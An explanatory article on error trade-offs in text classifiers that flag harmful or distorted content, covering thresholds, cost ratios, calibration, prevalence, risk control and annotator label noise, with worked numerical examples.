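# False positives and false negatives in text classifiers that flag harmful or distorted content, and the choice of threshold

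## What a flagging classifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

A text classifier is a computer program that sorts texts into classes. Online platforms, AI companies and helplines use classifiers to flag texts, or mark them as belonging to a class they want to find, such as hate speech, requests for dangerous help or messages from people in distress. That class is called positive, even when its contents are unpleasant, and everything else is called negative. A flag can lead to a post being removed, a person reviewing the text or action against an account.

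A flagging classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a text it flags that does not belong to the class it is meant to detect. A false negative is a text in that class that it fails to flag. A false positive may silence someone who broke no rule or waste a moderator's time, while a false negative may leave a threat online or a suicidal message unread.

### What the classifiers look for

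OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to its free classifier, lists thirteen categories, including hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and "illicit" advice such as how to shoplift. OpenAI's definitions count hateful language as hate when it targets an ethnic group but as harassment when it targets chess players. They also separate text that encourages self-harm from text whose writer intends to self-harm, since that writer may need help rather than a sanction. Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Jigsaw and Google, looks mainly for toxicity, which *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a conversation. The service closes after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

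Other classifiers look for cognitive distortions, which are habitual, biased ways of thinking that affect how people see themselves, other people and events. *Signs of Struggle* (Kuber, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who concludes after a breakup that "No one will ever love me again". *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) includes the examples of a person who gets no reply and infers that the friend must be angry, and one who treats anything short of success at the first attempt as complete failure. Most people think this way at times, but in depression and anxiety the patterns come more often and are harder to shift. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches patients to notice and reframe them. A classifier for distortions usually makes a yes-or-no decision about whether a text contains one. Kuber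 and colleagues wanted to detect distortions on the forums of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch organisation where people aged 8 to 18 write anonymously about bullying, sexuality and emotional trouble. They collected 37,691 posts, and moderators of a forum that size cannot review every one.

### From human labels to flags

The people who label texts for a classifier need instructions, because even a short sentence can be hard to categorize. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the instructions used at OpenAI. They class "I will kill you" as violence, although the same words might be unobjectionable in a novel. They exempt a hateful remark that a writer quotes to comment on it. OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases, and rewrote the instructions where annotators and its own auditors disagreed.

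Choosing texts for annotators at random works badly when the positive class is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so 10,000 random prompts would yield about four examples. They therefore combined random prompts with prompts that an earlier version of the model scored highly and prompts on which that version was most uncertain. This procedure, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many undesired texts for the rare categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes much the same procedure for the company's current model, with de-identified real data, expert annotation and synthetic examples.

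If several people labelled the same text, the builders merge their answers into one label, usually the majority label, which is the answer most annotators chose. For example, if two annotators call a text offensive and a third calls it normal, the builders label the text offensive. Training then adjusts the model until it tends to give higher scores to texts with positive labels than to texts with negative ones.

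The system flags every text whose score is at or above a threshold. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the classifier flagged a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. Developers can ignore these flags and set their own thresholds. OpenAI advises them to treat scores as signals and not as automatic blocks. It also warns that they may need to recalibrate rules based on the scores when it upgrades the model, because the same threshold can then produce different errors.

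### Counting the errors

Suppose that a service receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 150 messages, and 80 of those are harmful. A confusion table counts these messages by whether they are actually harmful and whether the classifier flagged them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 70 (false positives) | 830 (true negatives) | 900 |
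| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false negative rate is the share it misses (20 of 100, or 20%). Precision is the share of flags that are right (80 of 150, or 53%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags (70 of 900, or 7.8%). People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 47% here. Each harmless message has a small chance of being flagged, but there are nine times as many harmless messages as harmful ones, so they make up almost half of all flagged messages. Precision therefore depends on prevalence, the share of all messages that are harmful, which is 10% in this example.

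Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 91%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 90%. At the 0.04% prevalence of self-harm in OpenAI's sample, such a program would be right 99.96% of the time. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they checked their annotators' work, because agreement with an auditor could look arbitrarily high when harmless texts were abundant. They switched to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which excludes true negatives. F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. In the example, that is 160 divided by 250, or 0.64.

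A claim about which way a classifier leans means little until one knows whether it compares error rates or error counts. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026), a study of hateful memes, subtracts the false positive rate from the false negative rate, so a positive result means a lean towards missing harm. By that measure, the example classifier leans towards misses by 12.2 percentage points. By counts, a classifier over-flags when it flags more texts than the labels mark as positive, and under-flags when it flags fewer. The example over-flags, with 150 flags for 100 harmful messages, because it makes 70 false positives and only 20 false negatives. Both descriptions are correct, but comparing rates treats the harmful and harmless messages as groups of equal size, while comparing counts does not.

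### Moving the threshold

The operating point of a classifier is the pair of error rates that it has at the threshold in use. Suppose that the figures above belong to a threshold of 0.5. The service can lower or raise it without changing the model at all, with results such as these:

| Threshold | Flagged | False positives | False negatives | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | F1 |
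|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 205 | 5 | 22.8% | 5% | 32% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 70 | 20 | 7.8% | 20% | 53% | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 9 | 49 | 1.0% | 49% | 85% | 0.64 |

Raising the threshold removes some incorrect flags and some correct ones, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the builders need a model that separates the two classes better.

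At a threshold of 0.5, the service wrongly flags 70 harmless messages and misses 20 harmful ones, while at 0.7 it wrongly flags 9 and misses 49. The F1 score is the same to two decimals at both thresholds, so anyone who saw only that score would think the two settings were equally good. F1 and accuracy both add the two kinds of error together, so you can't tell from either how many errors are wrong flags and how many are misses.

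This happens with real classifiers too. Kuber and colleagues compared several ways of training a multilingual language model to find distortions in the Dutch posts. One method, DCCL, discouraged the model from relying on the differences between its English training texts, written by adults, and the Dutch posts, written by adolescents. Another, Empath, added information about the kinds of words in a post, such as words for fear or sadness. The F1 scores, averaged over both classes, were 0.73 for DCCL and 0.69 for Empath, and their overall error rates did not differ significantly.

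In a closer comparison on 94 posts, DCCL classified 66 correctly and Empath 70, but their errors differed. Of the 46 distorted posts, DCCL missed 26 and Empath missed 10. Of the other 48, DCCL wrongly flagged 2 and Empath 14. A forum that chose DCCL for its slightly better F1 would leave more than half of the distorted posts in this sample unflagged. The sample is small, and results are given for only one threshold per method, so part of the difference may come from the threshold rather than from what the models learned.

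### Why "truth" means a label made by people

All these measures compare the classifier's output with a reference label, which for harmful or distorted text is a decision that people made and that is then treated as correct. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) contrasts such labels with one from a well-known image dataset, in which a kayak was labelled "dolphin". That label was wrong in any context, whereas whether a sentence is offensive can depend on who wrote it, to whom, and who is reading.

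In the same paper, annotators relabelled 100 posts from a dataset about social bias. The original labels marked 60 of them as offensive. The number fell to 51 when the annotators looked for contexts in which the words could be normal, and to 46 when they asked whether a member of the group in question could say the same thing inoffensively. A classifier that flagged only the original 60 would make no errors by the original labels, but at least 14 false positives by the last set.

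Researchers measure how much annotators agree before they trust the labels. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

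Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians, A and C, each judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Both call 6 of them abnormal and 11 normal, and C alone calls the other 3 abnormal, so they agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. A calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal, so by chance both would say "abnormal" 13.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.45) and "normal" 38.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.55), for a total chance agreement of 52%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

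Like accuracy and F1, kappa does not show whether errors are false positives or false negatives. In all three disagreements in this case, C saw a problem and A did not. If A's judgements were the reference, C would have three false positives and no false negatives. Using C's judgements as the reference instead would give A three false negatives and no false positives, but F1 would still be 0.80.

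The correction for chance can be large. Herrmann and colleagues had two experts and one trained non-expert label memes for rude tone, then took the majority label. One expert and the non-expert agreed on 71% of the memes, but their kappa was only 0.39. Kuber and colleagues had two annotators label 100 posts for cognitive distortions. Their kappa was 0.52 at first and 0.88 after they discussed their disagreements. One of them then labelled 350 more posts alone.

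Such a history divides the texts into contested texts, on which the annotators first disagreed, and unanimous texts, on which they all agreed independently. The finished dataset often doesn't show the difference, since votes of two to one and three to none produce the same majority label. The toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, however, records the share of annotators who objected, so four out of five gives 0.8. Arhin and colleagues, like many users of such data, then cut the scale at 0.5 to get a yes or a no. Other researchers keep only the texts on which everyone agreed. Sage and colleagues object that this removes the borderline cases, which are arguably the most typical of real life, and that a classifier tested on the remaining texts will look better than it is.

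Disagreement between annotators also limits what a test can establish. Sage and colleagues cite a 2023 study of text messages between clinicians and people with serious mental illness, in which human annotators matched one another with an F1 of 0.63 on whether a message contained any distortion, and a trained model reached 0.62. When agreement is this low, some of the model's apparent errors are cases on which people disagree. Any habit the annotators share, such as calling doubtful texts harmless, enters the reference labels unnoticed.

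### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

We can calculate what a threshold will do if we know the error rates, the prevalence and how bad each kind of error is, but those numbers have to come from elsewhere. Studies of labels and disagreement can reveal bias in the labels used to judge a classifier. In controlled tests, researchers write or select texts whose right answer is as clear as possible. These tests help them find what triggers an error, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. An audit of representative posts can estimate that frequency for one platform and one period. Records of deployed systems show what happened to people after a flag, but they are much weaker evidence on false negatives because hardly anyone reviews the texts that a system let through.

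## Where to set the threshold: costs, prevalence and review capacity

To choose a threshold, someone has to decide how many false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative. They can then calculate the threshold if they know what the classifier's scores mean and how common the positive class is.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a classifier gives a message a probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the service flags the message, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the message alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging costs no more than leaving the message alone when

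(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN.

Solving for p gives the cost rule, which is to flag when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so it stays the same if both become twice as bad. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A helpline might judge that missing a suicidal message is 20 times as bad as checking on someone who is fine. Its threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and most of the messages it flags near that threshold will be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a comparable example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. A platform that deletes posts automatically might instead judge a wrongful deletion to be 20 times as bad as a miss, which puts its threshold at 20/21, or 95.2%.

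Correct decisions can have costs too. If a moderator spends one unit of time on every flag, the service bears that cost whether or not the message is harmful. If a miss costs 20 units, the service should flag a message when 20p is at least 1, so the threshold is 5% rather than 4.8%. The general rule uses the cost of each error minus the cost of the correct decision for the same text.

Elkan warns that people often set costs incorrectly by measuring them from different starting points. For example, a well-known dataset on bank loans came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal.

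Builders can also account for the costs during training, by giving some examples more weight or by repeating them. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compares such methods with thresholding, in which builders train the model without regard to costs and then use the costs to set the threshold. Elkan recommends thresholding for the types of model he studied. Thresholding also lets a service revise the costs without training a new model.

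### Calibration: when a score is a probability

The cost rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that 30% of the texts scored 0.3 are positive, and likewise for every other score. Many classifiers produce scores between 0 and 1 that are not calibrated.

A service can set its threshold too low if it treats scores as probabilities when they overstate the chance of harm. In the example of 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the service flagged 90 more messages when it lowered its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, but only 29 of those 90 (32%) were harmful. Of the 150 messages with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, 15 (10%) were harmful. A service that considered false positives and false negatives equally bad and treated the scores as probabilities would set its threshold at 0.5 and make 90 errors, compared with 58 at 0.7.

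A poorly calibrated classifier can still rank texts correctly. Elkan describes naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier that tends to rank examples correctly even though its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. Builders can use labelled texts to convert such scores into better probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Builders can also skip the conversion, count false positives and false negatives at each possible threshold on labelled texts, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.

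Calibration needs checking near the threshold the service will use. A classifier may be well calibrated on average because its probabilities are accurate for the many harmless texts, even though they are far off for the rare harmful ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found this pattern in a model that predicted 25 clinical conditions, where most of the miscalibration was in the positive class. Raising the share of harmful texts in the training data can also make the probabilities too high in ordinary use, unless the builders correct for it.

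### Why rare classes produce so many false flags

A short formula gives the effect of prevalence on precision. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Out of N texts, πN are positive and the classifier flags πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are negative and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

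A classifier that finds 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.025), or 94%, on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a realistic figure for hate speech on a large platform, 290 of every 100,000 texts are harmful. The classifier flags 232 of these, along with 4,986 of the 99,710 harmless texts. Its precision falls to about 4%, although it is no worse at telling the two classes apart.

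| Prevalence | Correct flags per 100,000 texts | Wrong flags per 100,000 texts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.29% | 232 | 4,986 | 4% |

At a precision of 50%, half of all flags are wrong, so πR = (1 − π)F, where π is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. With a prevalence of 0.29% and recall still at 80%, F would have to be 0.00232 / 0.9971, or about 0.23%, which is less than a twentieth of its original value.

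### What the curves show

A pair of error rates describes a classifier at only one threshold, so researchers draw curves to compare all thresholds. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds.

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Neither axis of the curve depends on prevalence, so the area is the same whether positives make up half of all texts or 0.29%, as long as the mix of texts within each class stays the same.

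A high area under the ROC curve is weak evidence that a classifier will work for a rare class. Suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the classifier can reach 80% recall with a 5% false positive rate. The area is then about 0.96, which most people would consider excellent. But at a prevalence of 0.29%, a service that wanted half its flags to be right would have to raise the threshold until recall fell to about 24%. Most of the area comes from false positive rates of 5% and above, which are too high for this purpose.

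*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the area under the precision-recall curve is not always the better measure when positives are rare, although many researchers conclude that it is. To calculate either area, one can set the threshold at the score of each positive text in turn and record the false positive rate. The area under the ROC curve is one minus the average of these rates. For the precision-recall curve, one first weights each rate in inverse proportion to the share of all texts that the classifier flags at that threshold. This share is small at high thresholds, so mistakes among the highest-scoring texts count for more.

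That weighting suits a service that acts only on its most confident flags, but not a helpline, which most needs to find the suicidal messages with low scores. McDermott and colleagues therefore advise choosing a measure by its intended use and by how much harm each kind of error does, however rare the class is. They also found that selecting models by the precision-recall area risks unfairness. In simulations with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, it favoured the group with more positives. In the more realistic of the two procedures shown, ranking within the other group got worse.

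Both areas are useful for comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used. A service setting a threshold needs to look at individual points on the curve and recalculate precision for its own prevalence.

### Rules for choosing an operating point

Services use several rules for choosing a threshold, which can give very different results with the same classifier. The table applies five of these rules to the example of 1,000 messages, with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as the only possible thresholds.

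| Rule | Where it suits | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | The service can say how bad one error is relative to the other | 0.3 if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false positive; 0.7 if the reverse is true |
| Best precision with recall of at least 90% | The service must find nearly all cases, such as suicidal messages, and a person checks the flags | 0.3, with precision of 32% |
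| Best recall with a false positive rate of at most 1% | The system removes or blocks texts automatically | 0.7, with recall of 51% |
| Best recall with at most 150 flags | A review team has a fixed number of hours | 0.5, with recall of 80% |
| Two thresholds with human review between them | The system can act alone on clear cases and people can judge the rest | 0.3 and 0.7, with 60 automatic actions and 240 reviews |

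The first rule needs only the error counts. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false positive, the 205 false positives and 5 misses at a threshold of 0.3 have a total cost of 205 + 20 × 5, or 305. The total is 470 at 0.5 and 989 at 0.7. If a false positive instead costs 20 times as much as a miss, the totals at the same three thresholds are 4,105, 1,420 and 229.

A recall floor is easier to agree on than a cost ratio, because a helpline can simply decide that it must find nine in ten people at risk. But the floor does not limit the number of flags. If the harmful texts are hard to recognize, the last few percentage points of recall may require flagging a large share of all texts.

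A cap on the false positive rate protects people who write harmless texts by keeping their average chance of being flagged low, but most flags can still be wrong. If 0.29% of texts are harmful, a set of 100,000 contains 290 harmful texts, and a 1% cap allows 997 false positives. A classifier that reached the cap would have a precision of at most 23%, even if it caught every harmful text.

A service with a fixed review budget ranks texts by score and reviews as many as it can, starting with the highest. The threshold then changes from day to day, and recall falls when more people write. If some misses are worse than others, it makes sense to rank texts by the probability that they are harmful multiplied by the cost of missing them, so that a possible death threat comes before a probable insult. For hospital alert systems, *Partial VOROS* (2025) sets a minimum precision and a maximum number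 of alerts, then looks for the threshold with the lowest cost within those limits.

Some teams instead choose the threshold with the highest F1 score. This leaves the trade-off between false positives and false negatives to a formula, and the resulting threshold depends on prevalence. In simulations for *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the best threshold by F1 rose sharply as positives became rarer and varied by more than 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

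Costs can also determine the two thresholds of the last rule. Suppose a review costs r and the reviewer is always right. Sending a text to review is better than leaving it alone when p × C_FN exceeds r, and better than acting automatically when (1 − p) × C_FP exceeds r. The reviewer should therefore see texts with probabilities between r / C_FN and 1 − r / C_FP. If a miss costs 20, a wrongful removal 10 and a review 1, the range is 5% to 90%. If a review costs 5, the range shrinks to 25% to 50%. Above a review cost of about 6.7, review is never worthwhile and a single threshold of 33% is best. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range further.

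Sending low-confidence decisions to human reviewers helps only if the classifier is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tested this with three hate speech classifiers, using costs from a survey of social media users. When errors were penalized and correct decisions earned no credit, the best policy was to send reviewers 20% to 32% of tweets from the training source, but at least 98% of tweets from a separate dataset. On the separate dataset, the classifiers were so often wrong with high confidence that there was little point in using them.

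In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two newer models, Jev and Laya, that return a decision with a probability or confidence value. Jev's confidence values were good enough in several settings to help select texts for human review, although they were not consistently calibrated. Laya's confidence values were less useful for finding the model's errors.

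### Guaranteeing a limit on misses

A threshold that misses 5% of the harmful texts in one sample may miss more in the next. Overconfident probabilities make this worse, and a fixed threshold based on costs then cannot guarantee any error rate (*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support*, 2026). *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that provides a guarantee without needing calibrated probabilities.

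To limit misses, a service first collects n harmful texts that it did not use in training. It then picks the highest miss rate it can accept, α, and sets the threshold as high as possible while keeping

(misses among the n texts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 harmful texts and a limit of 5%, the threshold can miss at most 9 of them, since (9 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 5%. Without the correction, it could miss 10. The correction adds 1 to both numbers to allow for the next, unseen harmful text. If that text comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 201. The classifier misses it only if its score is among the 10 lowest. With fewer than 19 harmful texts, the service can guarantee the 5% limit only by flagging everything.

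The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The harmful texts used to set the threshold and those that arrive later must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. This fails if people start to use new slang or if a different group joins the platform. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the limit loosens as the new data move away from the old.
- The error must have an upper limit and must not increase as the classifier flags more texts. Misses meet this condition, but the share of flags that are wrong does not, because it can go up or down as the threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the method to such measures, with a guarantee that requires a large sample relative to the number of thresholds under consideration. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also gives guarantees for measures of this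 kind.
- The limit holds on average over many possible samples, so one particular sample can produce a threshold that exceeds it. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to find polyps in medical images with a 10% limit on missed pixels, the average over 1,000 trials was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some of the trials therefore exceeded 10%.

The method also assumes that the labels are correct. If annotators tend to label doubtful threats as harmless, the guarantee does not cover those threats. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all harmful texts, so the miss rate could be 2% in one language and 20% in another.

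*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to systems that check a language model's output as it appears and raise an alarm when it seems unsafe. The paper also used a stricter version, which keeps to the limit for all but a small, chosen share of possible samples and usually needs more data. In a test on wrong answers to mathematics problems, the limit on misses held, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

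On harmful text, they limited false alarms instead, and the share of harmful responses the monitor caught depended on its classifier. A classifier trained for the dataset it was tested on caught nearly all of them, while a general safety classifier, tested on conversations in which testers tried to provoke bad behaviour, stayed below 80%. Risk control lets a service choose which error to limit, but it cannot make a weak classifier avoid both.

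### Which data to use

A service should set its threshold on texts that resemble the ones it will receive, but not on its test set. If it tries 100 thresholds on the test set and keeps the best, that threshold will have done well partly by chance, and the test set will no longer give a fair estimate of the error rates. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure the errors once on another.

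Even a test set carefully separated from the training data can mislead if its texts come from a different source than those the classifier will see in use. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained classifiers to flag text written by AI. On student essays from their own dataset, a classifier trained in the standard way did slightly better than one trained to rank AI texts above human ones. They then simulated a deployment with essays from other datasets. The standard classifier's lowest false positive rate was 91.41%, meaning it flagged nearly all the human-written essays as AI, while the other classifier's was 0.66%. Recall was about 85% for both.

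A threshold chosen on one dataset can perform poorly on another, even when the model does not change. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested models that look for flaws in the configuration files of software projects. They improved one model's F1 score from 79.69% to 85.43% by choosing thresholds on separate parts of their benchmark. When they applied general thresholds from the benchmark to 46 files from an older study, performance was worse than with the default threshold.

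Collecting representative data requires a lot of labelling when harmful texts are rare. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a service would have to label about 69,000 random texts to find 200 harmful ones. If it labels only texts that the classifier scores highly, it will leave out the harmful texts that the classifier tends to miss, and its estimate of the miss rate will be too low. One compromise is to sample from every score range and weight each text to reflect how likely the service was to select it. Prevalence can also differ between the sample and the place where the classifier is used. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a threshold rule that accounts for both the expected prevalence and the costs of errors.

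### Where the cost ratio comes from

Some effects of errors are easy to measure, such as the minutes a moderator spends on a false alarm. Judging how many wrongly deleted posts are as bad as one threat that stays online is much harder. Companies usually decide this themselves. Several surveys have measured public opinion on it, but most cover only one of the two types of error.

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, surveyed 2,564 people in the United States in late 2021. Each person judged 16 made-up cases in which an account spread misinformation. Respondents chose to remove the posts in 58% of cases about climate change denial, 66% about vaccines, 69% about election denial and 71% about Holocaust denial. They were 9 percentage points more likely to remove posts when the misinformation had severe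 consequences, such as deaths, than when it had none. Yet when they had to choose, 47% said protecting free expression mattered more to them than stopping disinformation. Among Republicans the figure was 64%, while 66% of Democrats put stopping disinformation first.

A survey by the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the University of Oxford covered about 13,500 people in ten countries in October and November 2024. According to TUM's *Global survey shows rejection of unrestricted freedom of expression* (2025), 79% overall wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence, compared with 63% in the United States. Only 17% of all respondents thought people should be free to post offensive content to criticize particular groups.

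*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 13,475 people in the same countries. Participants read a post that called for punishment of "filthy animals". The researchers varied whether it attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Overall, 72.4% of participants wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, and the share ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France. In every country, people who cared more about protection from harm than about free speech were more likely to want this. The gap between those who most favored protection and those who most favored free speech ranged from 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States.

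These results show that most people want platforms to act against plainly harmful posts. They do not provide a cost ratio, because the participants knew that the posts were false, misleading or hateful, and nobody asked them how many harmless posts they would be willing to lose.

Lammerts and colleagues measured how bad users consider each kind of error. They recruited 160 social media users, 24 of them for a pilot, and showed them tweets together with the decisions of an imaginary platform. Half the participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the decisions on an open-ended scale, where twice the number meant twice the strength. Wrongly flagging a harmless tweet received an average of −16.69 and missing a hateful one −28.08, so a miss was about 1.7 times as bad. In the text of the paper, they conclude the opposite, that users minded wrongful moderation more, but their figures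 do not support this. The other half of the participants used a fixed 100-point scale, on which a miss was only 1.2 times as bad.

By the simple cost rule, a ratio of 1.7 gives a threshold of 0.37. But the participants also valued correct decisions, rating leaving a harmless tweet alone at 36.32 points and catching a hateful one at 18.15. A false positive therefore loses 53.01 points compared with the right decision, and a miss loses 46.23, which raises the threshold to 0.53. Whether the same answers make a miss or a false positive the worse error thus depends on whether one counts the value of correct decisions. With only 68 people planned for each scale, the exact numbers are uncertain.

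### Who pays for the errors

A serious objection to the cost rule is that it adds up harms to different people. A false positive harms the person whose post is deleted, while a missed threat harms its target. The company that sets the ratio may suffer neither harm, and may care most about what its reviewers cost. Lammerts and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each harm depends on whose point of view one takes. They took the users' point of view, and note that this leaves out much of the harm to moderators who have to read hate speech.

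The total can also hide an unfair distribution of one kind of error. In the example of 1,000 messages, a threshold of 0.5 produces 70 false positives among 900 harmless messages. Suppose 100 of the harmless messages come from a minority whose dialect the classifier handles badly, and the classifier wrongly flags 40 of them. The false positive rate is then 40% for the minority and under 4% for everyone else, but the expected cost is the same as if the errors were spread evenly.

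Defenders of the rule can reply that every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody states it. Setting a threshold t on calibrated probabilities means treating a miss as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false positive, so a platform that removes posts only above 90% is treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a miss. In the example, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds only if a miss is between 2.1 and 9 times as bad as a false positive. The people harmed by the errors can dispute a written ratio much more easily than a default threshold of 0.5.

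The reply makes a convincing case for stating the ratio, but it does not show that one ratio is enough. Elkan allowed costs to differ between examples, so a service can assign a higher cost to missing a death threat than to missing an insult. To control how errors are distributed across groups, the service needs separate limits, such as a maximum false positive rate for each dialect or language. These limits may raise the total cost, and the service can enforce them only if it has enough labelled texts from each group to measure the rates.

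## How human labels make a classifier over-flag or under-flag

Even a carefully chosen threshold can produce too many or too few flags, because a classifier learns to predict its training labels, which may be wrong. If annotators make one kind of error more often than the other, or label an unusual sample of texts, the classifier's scores shift accordingly.

### When annotators make one error more often

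Suppose that annotators miss a share a of the truly positive texts and wrongly mark a share b of the negative ones. Take a group of similar texts, of which a share p are truly positive. The annotators correctly mark (1 − a)p of the group as positive and wrongly mark b(1 − p). A well-trained classifier therefore learns to give these texts a score of

q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives this formula. Solving it for p gives the true probability that corresponds to a threshold t:

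p = (t − b) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose annotators label 30% of harmful texts as harmless and 5% of harmless texts as harmful. For a classifier that accurately predicts their labels, a threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of harm of about 0.69. The classifier under-flags, because it doesn't flag texts that have a 50% to 69% chance of being harmful. If the two error rates are swapped, the threshold corresponds to a true probability of about 0.31, and the classifier over-flags. If the error rates are equal, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5.

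Whether a classifier over-flags or under-flags doubtful texts at a threshold of 0.5 depends on which of the annotators' error rates is higher, even if they make more errors of the other kind. If 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful, annotators who miss 30% of harmful texts (a = 0.30) and wrongly mark 5% of harmless ones (b = 0.05) make 30 errors of the first kind and 45 of the second. They label 115 texts harmful, 15 too many, but a classifier trained on their labels flags fewer doubtful texts at 0.5 than one trained on correct labels.

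In this example, plainly harmful texts score 0.70 and plainly harmless ones 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. But the helpline's much lower threshold of 0.048 would flag every message, and the platform's much higher threshold of 0.952 would flag none.

This kind of error does not change how the classifier ranks texts. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper from gamma-ray astronomy, points out that the ROC curve stays the same and the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. A service that knew a and b could flag every text that is more likely harmful than not by setting its threshold at 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.375.

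That correction assumes annotators are equally reliable on all texts. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) more realistically lets a and b vary from text to text. Suppose annotators miss 10% of hate against one group and 40% of hate against another, while b is 0.05 for both. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags texts about the first group when their true probability of being hateful exceeds 53%, but flags texts about the second only when it exceeds 82%. It also ranks some texts in the wrong order. A text about the second group with an 80% chance of being hateful scores 0.49, lower than the 0.56 for a text about the first group with a 60% chance.

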